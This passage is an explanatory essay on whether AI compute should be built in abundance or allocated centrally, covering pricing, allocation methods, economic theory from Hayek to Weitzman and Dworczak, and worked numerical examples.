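# Flooding the Market with AI Compute or Allocating It Centrally: The Arguments and Their Critics

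## What AI compute is and how it is shared out today

AI compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence models. For several years demand has often exceeded supply, and people disagree about the remedy. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wants to build so much compute that nobody has to choose among uses. In Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, the transcript of a 2026 interview, he says the best course is "to just flood the market". Others favour central allocation, in which a government or some other authority would assign at least part of the supply by need, public purpose or safety. Some critics add that the argument for abundance suits the companies that make it, because it is also an argument against rules that would slow them down.

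### Training, inference and the units of compute

Most AI chips are GPUs (graphics processing units). Engineers first designed GPUs for video games, but the chips also suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once. Developers use them for training and inference. Training builds a model by running a very large number of GPUs on a body of data for weeks or months, and it produces what Altman calls "a file of numbers". Inference runs the finished model to answer a request. Altman compares training to the 22 years a person spends growing up and getting an education, and inference to the second that an educated adult then needs to solve a physics problem.

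Training and inference compete for chips, but their demand follows different patterns. A large training run needs hundreds or thousands of GPUs at once, and its owner can usually plan when to run it. Inference requests arrive one at a time, cluster in working hours, and grow with the number of users.

Sellers price inference in tokens, the units of text (a short word, or a piece of a longer one) that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model in late 2026, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. The chips themselves are rented by the GPU-hour, or one GPU for one hour. *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, a page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives an example from March 2025 in which a customer reserves four servers of eight GPUs each for 48 hours. The resulting 1,536 GPU-hours cost $6,041, a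 little under $4 each.

The size of a whole data centre is usually given in gigawatts of electrical power. One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. This measures the power a site draws, and the amount of AI it produces with that power can change a good deal. Altman said the cost of getting one hard answer fell about a thousandfold between OpenAI's first reasoning model and the model it was selling about 16 months later.

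### Three markets

Compute is traded as chips, rented servers and tokens. The chip market has few sellers. Nvidia and AMD design most of the GPUs used for AI, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips for both, so a customer who switches from Nvidia to AMD still depends on TSMC. When the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* raised this in October 2025, Altman answered that he would like TSMC "to just build more capacity". Chip buyers have to commit large sums well before they earn any revenue from the chips.

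The owners of chips then rent them out. AWS and Google Cloud do so alongside their other services, and CoreWeave, a newer company, specialises in it. An AI developer may also rent from a company better known for something else. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it has taken all the capacity of a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceX.

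Most people encounter compute only in the last market, where developers sell the use of their models. Programmers and businesses pay by the token, while individuals more often pay for a monthly subscription with a usage allowance. Altman expects that every model provider will essentially be selling tokens "on a meter", as a utility sells water.

### Ways of dividing a limited supply

Five methods cover most cases of sharing out a scarce resource: the highest bid, the queue, the equal quota, the priority list and the lottery. AI companies mix these methods, often within a single product.

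Selling to the highest bidder gives the good to whoever pays most. The pure form is an auction, but AWS posts an hourly rate for reserved GPUs and takes payment up front. It revises the rate from time to time and says the changes follow supply and demand. In January 2026 the rate for one type of server rose from $34.608 to $39.799 an hour in every region at once. Corey Quinn, a cloud-cost consultant quoted by InfoQ (2026), disputed AWS's explanation and called the rise "a policy decision". His objection has some force, since local supply and demand would be unlikely to move by the same 15 per cent everywhere. Even where compute goes to those who pay for it, the seller may have set the price at its own discretion.

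Cheaper rentals give buyers a weaker claim to the capacity. An AWS guide, reposted as HKU SPACE's *Secure short-term GPU capacity for ML workloads*, describes "spot" servers at discounts of up to 90 per cent, which AWS can take back when it needs the capacity. Long contracts also go to buyers with money, but they commit the capacity years ahead. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* states that the company's average contract had lengthened from four years to five and that customers had committed to $66.8 billion of future business. By the third quarter of 2026 that backlog had reached about $132.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). A new buyer willing to pay more than an existing customer has to wait for the contract to end or persuade the customer to sublet.

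A queue serves people in order of arrival, so it favours those who can wait. Google Cloud runs one for training jobs. If the requested chips are busy, the job waits up to one day by default, or indefinitely if the customer prefers, according to Google Cloud's *Schedule training jobs based on resource availability*. A similar arrangement, described in Google Cloud's *Use Dynamic Workload Scheduler*, holds requests that would previously have failed because a region had run out of GPUs. It then provides all the machines together, since half a cluster is of little use.

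OpenAI in effect sells priority. Customers pay twice the standard rate for its Fast mode, which should stay quicker "even during peak demand", according to OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*. A still faster tier costs six times the standard rate on some models. Customers pay 30 per cent less for a background job if they allow two hours for it, and 40 per cent less if they allow eight. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* says that if a customer's traffic climbs too quickly while the service is struggling, OpenAI may move some Fast mode requests back to the standard tier and bill them at the standard rate.

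An equal quota gives everyone the same maximum. Subscription usage caps are a kind of quota, equal among people on the same plan but unequal between plans. Starting in December 2026, OpenAI is merging the allowances for ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, and counting them in tokens. A subscriber who runs out can wait for the reset, move to a more expensive plan or buy credits, according to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, so the same person can face a quota, a queue and a price. OpenAI had not disclosed the size of the new allowance when Keverenge (2026) reported the change in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*.

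Such quotas can follow supply closely, as Anthropic's have. In March 2026 the company made its five-hour allowances run down faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported an employee's estimate that about 7 per cent of users would hit limits they would otherwise have missed, but only around 2 per cent of those on the most expensive plan. Once it had the SpaceX data centre, Anthropic removed the peak-hour reduction for individual subscribers to Claude Code, its programming tool, and doubled the tool's five-hour limits.

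With a priority list, an authority ranks users or uses and serves them from the top. AI companies do this internally when they divide chips among their own teams. The closest equivalent for outside customers is vetted access. OpenAI lists a cybersecurity model and a life-sciences model under the heading "Trusted Access". Both have a price per token like any other model, but customers must also be vetted. Governments can restrict access too, as the US government did in 2026 with Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Security experts criticised that decision in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. Such restrictions concern what a user might do with a model, so no quantity of chips would make them unnecessary.

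Finally, a lottery gives every claimant the same chance. Governments use lotteries for some visas and school places, which would be worthless if split among claimants. Compute for a training run is somewhat similar, because the run needs all its chips together.

### Scarcity and shortage

People in this dispute use "scarce" to describe both scarcity and shortage, which causes confusion. A good is scarce when there isn't enough to meet every wish for it, so using it for one purpose means giving up others. Bread and nearly everything else with a price are scarce in this sense. A shortage is narrower and occurs when buyers willing to pay the going price still cannot get the good. It lasts only while something keeps the price from rising. If sellers raised the price far enough, some buyers would give up and the shortage would end, even if no new chips were made.

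Prices in the AI market change slowly. Contracts fix rents for years, posted rates change only every few months, and subscribers on a flat monthly fee pay nothing extra for another request. When demand rises, caps and queues therefore limit use in place of a higher price.

Altman describes both shortage and scarcity in a single sentence. Without enough compute, he says, OpenAI either "can't sell it", which is a shortage, or "the price gets really high" and it goes to rich people, which is scarcity without a shortage. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Big Technology's summit that there would not be enough compute in the world "to satisfy all the demand". He was comparing the 10 or 20 million people who then used AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) with the billion or so who use ChatGPT. His claim is mostly about scarcity, because he was counting uses that people would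 like to make of AI, at prices nobody has yet specified.

The evidence for a shortage in the strict sense is mixed in 2026. The Miami Herald reported that AWS raised some reserved rates by about 20 per cent in July, and CoreWeave's chief executive described its capacity as "sold out" in August, according to Gerut (2026), in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*. But by late November The Information had published *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, followed shortly by *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, so the shortage may be easing, at least for some kinds of server. A glut of servers would not refute Brockman, whose point is about how much compute people want rather than how much they order. Sold-out data centres also do not prove that a planner should step in, since higher prices would also bring demand into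 line with supply.

### Four users and 100 GPU-hours

An invented example shows how the methods differ. A data centre has 100 GPU-hours to give out this week, and four users want 50 each. A trading firm would pay up to $12 per GPU-hour, a software company $8, a university laboratory $5 and a rural clinic $2. Each GPU-hour costs $3 to produce, including the chips, the building and the electricity. The last column of the table shows the total that users were willing to pay for the hours they received.

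| Method | Trading firm | Software company | Laboratory | Clinic | Value at willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bid | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | $1,000 |
| Equal quota | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | $675 |
| Planner who puts health and research first | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | $350 |

When the hours go to the highest bidders, any price above $5 and up to $8 leaves two buyers for the 100 hours. This ends the shortage, but the laboratory and the clinic get no hours. No other division scores higher in the last column, because this method gives the hours to the users who would pay most.

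The column may not measure the right thing, because the clinic's $2 reflects its budget as well as the value of its work. Suppose each hour the clinic uses gives $20 of benefit to patients who pay nothing for it. The planner's division is then worth $1,250, compared with $1,000 for the bidders', and it is worth more whenever the benefit exceeds $15 an hour. But the planner has to know the size of the benefit, and the clinic has good reason to exaggerate, as does every other claimant. A planner with a different purpose, such as raising export earnings, might put the software company first.

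The equal quota looks fair, but if each job needs its full 50 hours, giving each user 25 hours finishes no jobs, and the true value of that row is zero. A lottery that draws two winners gives each user an even chance of 50 hours. Two jobs get done, and their combined value averages the same $675.

If the supply doubles to 200 hours, enough for everyone, competition among sellers pushes the price down towards $3 an hour, below which they lose money. The trading firm, the software company and the laboratory each buy their 50 hours. The clinic, which can pay only $2, still goes without, while 50 hours stand idle. There is no shortage, because everyone willing to pay the going price gets served. For the clinic to buy its hours, either the cost of production has to fall to $2 an hour or someone has to cover the missing dollar an hour, $50 in all.

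An owner with idle machines might still accept the clinic's $2. Once the chips are installed, running them costs little beyond electricity, and any price above that is better than nothing, which is why spot servers can be so cheap. But the clinic would be using spare capacity, and could lose it whenever a customer paying the full rate wanted it. And an investor who expected only $2 for those last 50 hours would not have built the machines to supply them.

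## The case for flooding the market

Altman made his remark about flooding the market on 11 March 2026, at a Washington summit run by the investment company BlackRock, while explaining why OpenAI commits so much money to data centres ahead of its revenue. According to Rev's transcript, he expected demand for AI to keep climbing and saw three bad outcomes if supply fell behind: OpenAI would be unable to sell what people wanted to buy, the price would rise until AI went to the rich, or society would make "central planning decisions" about which uses deserved the limited supply. He thought such decisions "almost always go badly". The interviewer, Adebayo Ogunlesi, did not ask why. Ogunlesi sits on OpenAI's board, as Dellinger noted in *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* (2026).

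### How the argument took shape

Altman had named other dangers in an earlier essay, *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), which the technology writer Siegler quotes in *An AI Call to Arms*. Without enough infrastructure, Altman wrote, AI would be "a very limited resource that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for rich people. Siegler read the essay as an appeal to governments, because OpenAI could raise money by itself but needed their help with power and other resources. Altman's later complaint about planners therefore concerns only who receives compute, and doesn't rule out governments helping to produce it.

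A year later, in *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman made the choice more concrete. Ten gigawatts of compute might let AI work out how to cure cancer, or might provide a personal tutor for every student on earth. If there were only enough compute for one, somebody would have to choose, and Altman wrote that "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". He proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. At that rate, putting one project first would delay the other by only ten weeks. But Altman also expected the factory to take years, and until it exists the choice is as hard as he described.

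In the same essay he suggested that access to AI may one day count as a fundamental human right. This is hard to reconcile with a market, since a right does not usually depend on the ability to pay. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, came closer to describing such access. They want AI to be available to everyone "to use as much as they need", and they compare it with the arrival of electricity in rural American towns in the 1920s. The comparison supports their case less than they suppose. By the mid-1930s cities had plenty of electricity, but most American farms still had none, because private utilities did not expect to recover the cost of the lines. Many farms got electricity only after the federal government began lending to rural cooperatives.

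Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave the most businesslike version of the argument in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). She describes a cycle in which cheaper AI makes more work worth doing, the extra use brings in revenue, and the revenue pays for research and infrastructure that make AI cheaper again. Her example is that OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent the day before, to $0.20 per million tokens read. Some of the savings required no new buildings, because OpenAI had used another of its models to improve the software that serves customers, cutting the cost of serving them by 20 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 40 times as much as Luna, so the cheap models are still not the best ones.

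Friar also writes that the objective "is not to build the most infrastructure" but to have the right capacity at the right time, "against credible demand", which presumably means demand from customers who can pay. This is a more cautious plan than flooding the market, as one would expect from a finance chief.

### Supporters with no model to sell

Diogo Costa is president of the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), an American free-market organisation. He wrote FEE's *The Affordability Crisis Is Coming for AI* (2026) after New York's governor ordered a one-year pause on state environmental permits for the largest new data centres. Costa compares such pauses with the zoning rules that made American housing expensive. Existing residents come to hearings to oppose construction, but the people who would have lived in the new homes do not. The people who would depend on cheap compute in ten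 years will likewise be absent from hearings on data centres. Officials then block supply, the price rises, and politicians respond with subsidies, exemptions and rationing.

On this account, compute has to be rationed because too little of it was built. Costa expects free versions of AI models to be among the first things cut in a compute shortage, which would hurt people in poor countries most. He also cites studies in which AI raised the productivity of less skilled workers more than that of others. If so, high prices would shut out many of the people with the most to gain.

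American Action Forum's *A Quick Refresher on Markets* defends markets in a related dispute over capital. The think tank was answering a proposal that the US government steer cheap loans and subsidies towards sectors, such as housing, that may be losing investment to AI. It replies that capital allocated by government "will go to the cronies", and asks why these sectors do not show a higher return if they matter more. The worry about cronies also applies to compute, since an official who assigns GPU-hours will hear most from the firms with the most lobbyists. The argument about returns is weaker, because returns to investors can leave out benefits to other people. In the example of the four users, each of the clinic's hours gave $20 of benefit to patients who paid nothing, so no investor would have received any of it.

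The American Action Forum does not argue for a flood, either. It is content for the money to go elsewhere if AI earns less than investors hope. Altman both trusts markets and wants a very large amount of compute, but a person can easily hold one view without the other.

The wish for more supply is part of a wider movement in American politics named after Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's book *Abundance* (2025). Klein and Thompson begin and end with the question "Can we solve our problems with supply?", which Farrell quotes in *The Abundance Debate We're Not Having*. Some people in this movement see no conflict between building more compute and allocating it. Frazier (2025), in *How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish*, calls for faster permits and publicly owned compute. In the good future he imagines, a project that predicts severe storms receives "priority compute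 allocation" and saves thousands of lives.

### The argument step by step

Altman gives the argument in a few sentences of an interview. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. People want to do far more with AI than the available compute allows, and demand will keep growing.
2. As long as supply lags behind, would-be buyers go unserved, or the price sends compute to the rich, or a planner decides who gets it.
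3. Each of these is bad, and planning usually goes badly even when the planner means well.
4. Enough building would lower the price so far that nobody had to choose among uses.
5. Building that much, that fast, does less harm than the outcomes it prevents.

It follows that companies should build as much compute as they can, as fast as they can. Altman states the first three premises close together and leaves the other two unstated. Theory can't settle what happens to prices or what harm the building does, since these are questions of fact, but it is more useful on planning.

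### Why economists distrust planners

Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known reason in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Suppose tin becomes harder to get, because either a source of supply has failed or someone has found a new use for it. Its users do not need to know which. They see a higher price and use less, some switch to a substitute, and the makers of the substitute adjust. The relevant knowledge is spread among thousands of people, and much of it concerns what Hayek called "the particular circumstances of time and place", which nobody could write down for a ministry. He concluded that a planner could not collect this knowledge in time, but that changing prices let the people who have it act on it.

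This argument applies well to compute, because only a company's own engineers know whether a job could wait until morning or whether a smaller model would do. OpenAI's discounts for background jobs give customers a reason to reveal that they can wait, so nobody at OpenAI has to judge whose work is urgent. A committee assigning GPU-hours would have to ask applicants, and they would all say their jobs were urgent.

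The argument is weaker where prices hardly move. Because much compute is sold under long contracts or at posted rates, its price reflects less of this scattered knowledge than the price of tin did in Hayek's example. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) proposes an open market, pointing to crude oil futures, which began in the 1980s, and radio spectrum auctions. Anyone who relies on Hayek's argument should favor a market like this.

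Ludwig von Mises raised a different difficulty in 1920. If the state owns every mine and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices, and a planner cannot work out whether a use costs more than it yields. Mises was writing about whole economies under socialism. A government that assigned a tenth of its country's GPU-hours could still look up the price of the rest and use it to calculate what its decisions cost. His argument is therefore much stronger against assigning all compute by decree than against reserving a share of it.

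Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) bases its "Misesian account" on Ludwig von Mises's idea that one government intervention creates the problem that prompts the next. It argues that slow permits and policies that closed power plants had already strained the American grid before data centres arrived and officials decided to restrain them.

High prices also pay for new supply. In the example of the four users and 100 GPU-hours, each hour costs $3 to produce. If hours sell for $6, the owner earns $3 on each, and the profit attracts rivals, who keep building until the price is back near $3. If the government instead caps the price at $3 from the start so that the laboratory can afford its hours, three of the four users want 150 hours in total but only 100 exist. The shortage lasts because nobody would profit by building the other 50.

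The government could instead buy 50 hours at the market price and give them to the laboratory. This would add to demand and give builders more reason to expand. The argument about incentives therefore applies strongly to price caps and seized capacity, but hardly at all to public purchase.

### Competition or volume

Altman speaks of quantity, but private companies will supply the quantity only under certain conditions. Suppose one company owns the data centre, can add to it at the same $3 an hour, and has to charge everybody the same price. These are its sensible options:

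| Price per GPU-hour | Buyers | Hours sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | Trading firm | 50 | $450 |
| $8 | Trading firm and software company | 100 | $500 |
| $5 | Trading firm, software company and laboratory | 150 | $300 |

The company earns the most by charging $8, so it never builds capacity for the 50 hours that the laboratory wants, even though the laboratory would pay $5 for something that costs $3. If several companies competed, the $8 price would not last, because any of them could undercut the others and win the laboratory's business too. Private builders will therefore flood the market only if they face competition, or at least a real threat that new firms will enter.

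The exception is when the lone company can charge each buyer a different price. It will then build the extra hours and sell them to the laboratory for $5 while the trading firm keeps paying $12. The supply of compute grows, but existing customers don't benefit.

A government could also produce volume without competition. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, discusses a left-wing version of abundance called "Red Plenty", in which the state cuts the rules that bind its own agencies so that they can plan and provide more effectively. This approach would satisfy every premise about supply, though it is presumably not what Altman has in mind.

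It is uncertain how much competition there will be. Altman told Stratechery in 2025 that he did not expect AI to be a winner-take-all market "or even close to it". By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, thinks the two companies are on track to control most of the world's usable compute, because they earn more from it than anyone else and can outbid other buyers. Two big rivals may still compete hard on price, though both depend on the same few chip suppliers. Hayek himself observed that few people like the halfway house between central planning and competition when they see it. In that arrangement, which he equated with monopoly, organised industries do the planning.

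### "Too cheap to meter"

At BlackRock's summit, Altman said he wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", a phrase he took from the energy industry, where he conceded it "didn't quite work". Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, used it in a 1954 speech to science writers, predicting that their children would have electricity that cheap in their homes. Historians disagree about whether he meant ordinary nuclear power or fusion, which the government was then researching in secret. Household electricity is still metered. Nuclear fuel costs little for the electricity it yields, but power stations are expensive and households also pay for the grid, so even free fuel would have left most of the bill in place.

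A data centre has a similar problem, since the owner spends most of the money on chips and buildings before selling anything. Altman does not seem to take the slogan literally. He called it "a nice aspiration" in 2024, according to Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024). According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025), he predicted in an essay the following year that the cost of intelligence would eventually approach that of electricity, which is very cheap but still metered.

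The slogan may still come true for some uses. Altman put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for nearly 20,000 queries, so billing for each one would make little sense. But no flat fee could sensibly cover both these queries and the largest jobs. OpenAI spent about $10 million of compute on a single proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Altman gave that figure in an October 2026 interview, translated in Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026).

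Customers may also prefer to pay by the token. According to Huxiu, Altman dislikes charging this way, and OpenAI had planned to charge by the task for its next generation of models, but its customers objected strongly. They preferred token pricing, even if it cost them more, because they did not trust a price they could not break down.

### Other ways to share a short supply

Altman argues by elimination, so his list of bad outcomes needs to be complete. Its most obvious omission is allocation by the companies themselves. Tunguz (2026) quotes Friar as saying that OpenAI was making "some very tough trades" over projects it lacked the compute to pursue. According to Altman's account in Huxiu, OpenAI employees have wide discretion over compute, but heavy use counts against them when they seek promotion, and large amounts go to those who can show that their work is very important. This is central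 allocation on a small scale by people who know the work, and Altman describes it without any sign of disapproval.

Governments also limit access for reasons that have little to do with deciding which uses matter most. According to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, when Anthropic planned to let more customers use one of its advanced models, the US government intervened, citing both security and a lack of compute. More chips would have addressed only the lack of compute. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects access to the best models to become "scarce and selective" in general, whatever happens to the supply of ordinary tokens.

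A government could also guarantee everyone some access to AI and leave the rest to the market. In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, Frazier (2026) argues for popular access, fearing a society in which opportunity and justice go to those with the largest AI budgets. With such a guarantee, officials would not have to decide whether work on cancer matters more than tutoring.

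Altman's views on democracy make his third outcome even harder to define. Later in the interview at BlackRock's summit, he said that the rules and limits for AI should come from the people, through the democratic process, and that neither companies nor a government should impose their will. A legislature that voted to reserve some compute for hospitals would be following that process and also making a central planning decision. Altman did not explain how to distinguish democratic rules from central planning.

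These omissions defeat the argument by elimination, but a simpler argument still holds. A larger supply leaves more to share under any method of allocation. An equal quota gives each person more, a priority list reaches further down, and a lottery has more winners. This is a good reason to build more compute if building it does not cost too much, but it is no reason to refuse hospitals or laboratories a reserved share in the meantime.

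### Who goes first while supply is growing

Altman offers little guidance for the years before compute becomes abundant. In March 2026 he said he was "hoping for a miracle" in efficiency, so that models would need much less power while the industry built the infrastructure. He also described large Indian companies pressing him on how much capacity they could buy and how long they could reserve it. So in practice, early compute goes to those who can sign a large contract early. The bottleneck remained six months later, when Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, saw it reflected in OpenAI's product pricing.

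By October, Altman was treating the matter as open. He told an interviewer that if one company can spend $10,000 on compute and its competitor can spend $100,000, the result is obvious. He called how society should think about allocating compute a big question, but did not propose an answer (Huxiu).

Altman's view of demand makes the question harder to put off. Speaking at Stanford in June 2026, he said that demand for intelligence has almost no natural limit and that each person might one day keep ten or even a hundred agents running. He added that the compute shortage may, in a sense, last as long as AI keeps improving, Li reports in *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则，而智能将成为人类社会的下一代公用事业*. Patel argues in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that better models could raise chip prices while supply grows, because each chip would do more valuable work.

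If Altman is right about demand, there may never be enough compute for everyone who wants it. Building more could still make AI cheaper every year, and the clinic that can pay only $2 might eventually get its hours. Until then, someone has to decide whether the clinic waits, and at present the companies that sell compute make most of those decisions.

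## The case for deciding who gets scarce compute

Most supporters of central allocation want a share of compute set aside for certain users, a rule about who goes first in a shortage, or a limit on certain uses. Almost nobody proposes that a government plan all compute. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, wants publicly owned compute and guaranteed access to AI for everybody. At a panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, called for a tax on tokens and a "pause for governance." The US government has already imposed a limit by restricting Anthropic's Fable 5. All of these measures could coexist with a market for the remaining compute.

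### When willingness to pay does not show need

In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026), a British journalist, writes that he pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and sometimes uses up his allowance, then has to wait hours or even days for more. The next plan costs $100, and he would have to give up things like Netflix to afford it. The limit is an annoyance for him, but he expects AI agents to one day manage people's money and negotiate with the government over their benefits, and he asks what the same limit would then do to the poor.

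A high price turns away people who have little use for a good, which is what defenders of markets like about it. It also turns away people who have little money. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective...* (1977), worked out which effect is larger. He compared two ways of dividing a fixed supply: selling it at the price that clears the market, and giving everybody the same ration. In his model each person wants to buy

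x = A − Bλp + ε

where x is the quantity and p the price. A and B are the same for everyone. Need is ε, measured by how much more or less a person would buy than others with the same income, and it averages zero. The value of an extra dollar to that person is λ, which averages one and is higher for the poor, so a given price deters them more. Weitzman assumed that need and income are unrelated.

Ideally, each person would get the average amount plus their own ε, which is what they would buy if all incomes were equal. Weitzman scored each method by its average squared distance from this ideal. An equal ration ignores need, so its score is the variance of need, V[ε]. A market responds to need correctly but responds to money as well, so its score is B²p̂²V[λ], where p̂ is the market-clearing price. The market therefore does better when

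V[ε] > B²p̂²V[λ]

and the ration does better when the inequality runs the other way. Prices suit a society where needs vary a lot and incomes do not, and rations suit the opposite.

Suppose four students share 200 GPU-hours, and each demands x = 90 − 10λp + ε hours at a price of $p an hour. Two are rich (λ = 0.5) and two are poor (λ = 1.5). In each pair, one student needs 10 hours more than average (ε = 10) and the other 10 fewer (ε = −10). The market clears at $4 an hour.

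| Student | Ideal hours | Market at $4 | Equal ration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, high need | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| Rich, low need | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Poor, high need | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Poor, low need | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 400 | 100 |

The ration does better because the market gives more hours to the rich student with little need than to the poor student with great need. The market would do better if needs differed from the average by 30 hours instead of 10, because the ration's error would rise to 900 while the market's stayed at 400. The market would also do better if the students' incomes were closer together, since its error falls to 16 with λ at 0.9 and 1.1.

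The result also depends on the supply of compute. With only 160 hours to share, the price rises to $5 and the market's error to 625. With 280 hours, the price is $2 and the two methods tie. Above 280 hours, the market does better. So in this model a large enough build-out removes the reason for rationing, as Altman hopes, but that reason is strongest while compute is scarce.

Weitzman also stated the condition in a testable form. Rationing does better if income differences account for more than half of the variation in what people buy. An AI company that knew its subscribers' incomes could check whether this holds for their token use.

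The model suits people better than companies. A trading firm bids high because it expects a profit, and it is unclear what "the value of an extra dollar" would mean for a firm. Much of the world's compute goes to buyers like that. Weitzman's formula also leaves out where the buyers' money goes, which he warned might matter more than anything the formula includes.

### Goods that people want shared equally

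Weitzman confined his argument to goods whose fair distribution society treats as an end in itself, such as basic food, shelter, medical care, legal aid and education. The economist James Tobin had defended that attitude in a 1970 essay, *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*. People who accept large differences in income may still object when those differences decide who gets a doctor, and Tobin thought that some scarce goods should be shared more equally than the ability to pay for them. A retrospective with the same title (Dimand 2003) describes Tobin's programme as combining cash for the poor with equal, non-market distribution of essentials.

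Compute is hardly essential in 2026. O'Malley suggests it could become like the smartphone, which people once managed without and now need for ordinary life. If he is right, Tobin's argument will apply to a basic amount of AI use well before it applies to training runs.

The argument also depends on how supply responds to price. Interfluidity's *Price rationing* (2023) accepts pricing designer handbags so that only the wealthy can buy them, but is much more critical of rationing food, water and housing by price when they are not clearly abundant. A surge in demand mostly increases production in a competitive industry, but mostly raises prices in one dominated by a few firms, where inequality then does more damage. AI chips are closer to the second case, since Nvidia and AMD both depend on TSMC.

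### Letting buyers sort themselves

A planner who wants to help the poor often cannot tell who is poor. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour studied this problem in *Redistribution Through Markets* (2021) and found that controlling the price can be best, even though it causes rationing, when inequality among buyers or among sellers is large and shows up in how people trade. Dworczak's *Inequality and Market Design* (2024) describes such a scheme for buyers, who choose between a high price with certain delivery and a low price with a risk of getting nothing.

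Suppose a trading firm, a software company, a laboratory and a clinic each want 50 of a data centre's 100 GPU-hours and would pay up to $12, $8, $5 and $2 an hour respectively. The planner sells 50 hours outright at $8 an hour and holds a draw for the right to buy the other 50 at $2. The trading firm buys outright because it is certain to gain $4 an hour. The software company would gain nothing at $8, so it enters the draw with the laboratory and the clinic. Measured by willingness to pay, the 100 hours are worth $850 on average, compared with $1,000 if they all went to the highest bidders, so giving the laboratory and the clinic a chance lowers the total by $150.

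The draw also helps the software company, which it wasn't meant to help. A low bid may come from a poor buyer or from one who isn't very interested, and the scheme treats them alike. In Dworczak's simplest model, rationing can therefore be worthwhile only if, at some level of willingness to pay, the planner values a dollar for buyers more than twice as much as a dollar for the average person. If bids mostly reflect interest rather than wealth, a plain price is better.

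Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour were more pessimistic about rationing buyers in a 2018 draft. Under the draft's conditions, rationing never helps if the planner can hand out money, because the poorest people do not buy the good at any likely price and only a payment reaches them. If the planner cannot hand out money, rationing may be the only tool left. A 2026 survey, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, lists rationing among the methods that can be optimal when money is worth more to some participants than to others.

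### Why not give people money?

Economists usually answer these arguments by proposing cash instead. A poor family with an extra $50 a month can spend it on tokens or on rent, and it knows better than a ministry which it needs. A quota of tokens is worth less to the family than the cash unless it would have bought the tokens anyway.

Weitzman agreed with the principle but thought it had little practical use, because the people who lose from high prices are almost never compensated. He considered letting people sell their rations, which leaves both buyer and seller better off. But a poor student who badly needs compute might well sell their ration, so resale would not necessarily get compute to those who need it most.

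A stronger version of the reply says that governments should redistribute through income tax and leave the markets for particular goods alone. Atkinson and Stiglitz proved in 1976 that this works if people differ only in how much they can earn (and if what they like to buy does not depend on how much they work). Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, allow people to differ in their tastes as well. They find that income tax is still enough if three things are true:

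1. A person's tastes do not affect how much an extra dollar is worth to them.
2. Society has no special concern for people with particular tastes.
3. Tastes reveal nothing about earning power.

If any of these fails, intervening in the market for a good can improve on income tax alone. In health care, for example, two people may earn the same low wage, but one is ill and has to spend most of it on treatment. An income tax treats them alike, while a subsidy for basic treatment helps the one who is short of money. Intervening in the market for compute could similarly help somebody who suddenly needs an AI agent to contest an eviction.

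The third condition may fail because heavy users of AI are mostly well-paid programmers, in which case the model implies that compute should be taxed. The model also tends to imply subsidising the first units a person buys and taxing large purchases. Kang and Watt (2024), in *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution*, reach a similar mix of a public option, subsidies that vary with the amount consumed, and a private market. This research gives some support to a token floor, but much less to having a planner assign every user an amount.

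### Uses that benefit people who do not pay

Buyers, rich or poor, will spend too little on compute when the benefits go to other people. Basic science has this problem because anyone can use a published result. A company that finds a reliable way to stop models deceiving their users has the same problem, since rivals can copy the method without sharing the cost. Outside scrutiny of AI companies is even harder to fund through the market, because the public benefits while the company being examined may lose money if the examiners find faults.

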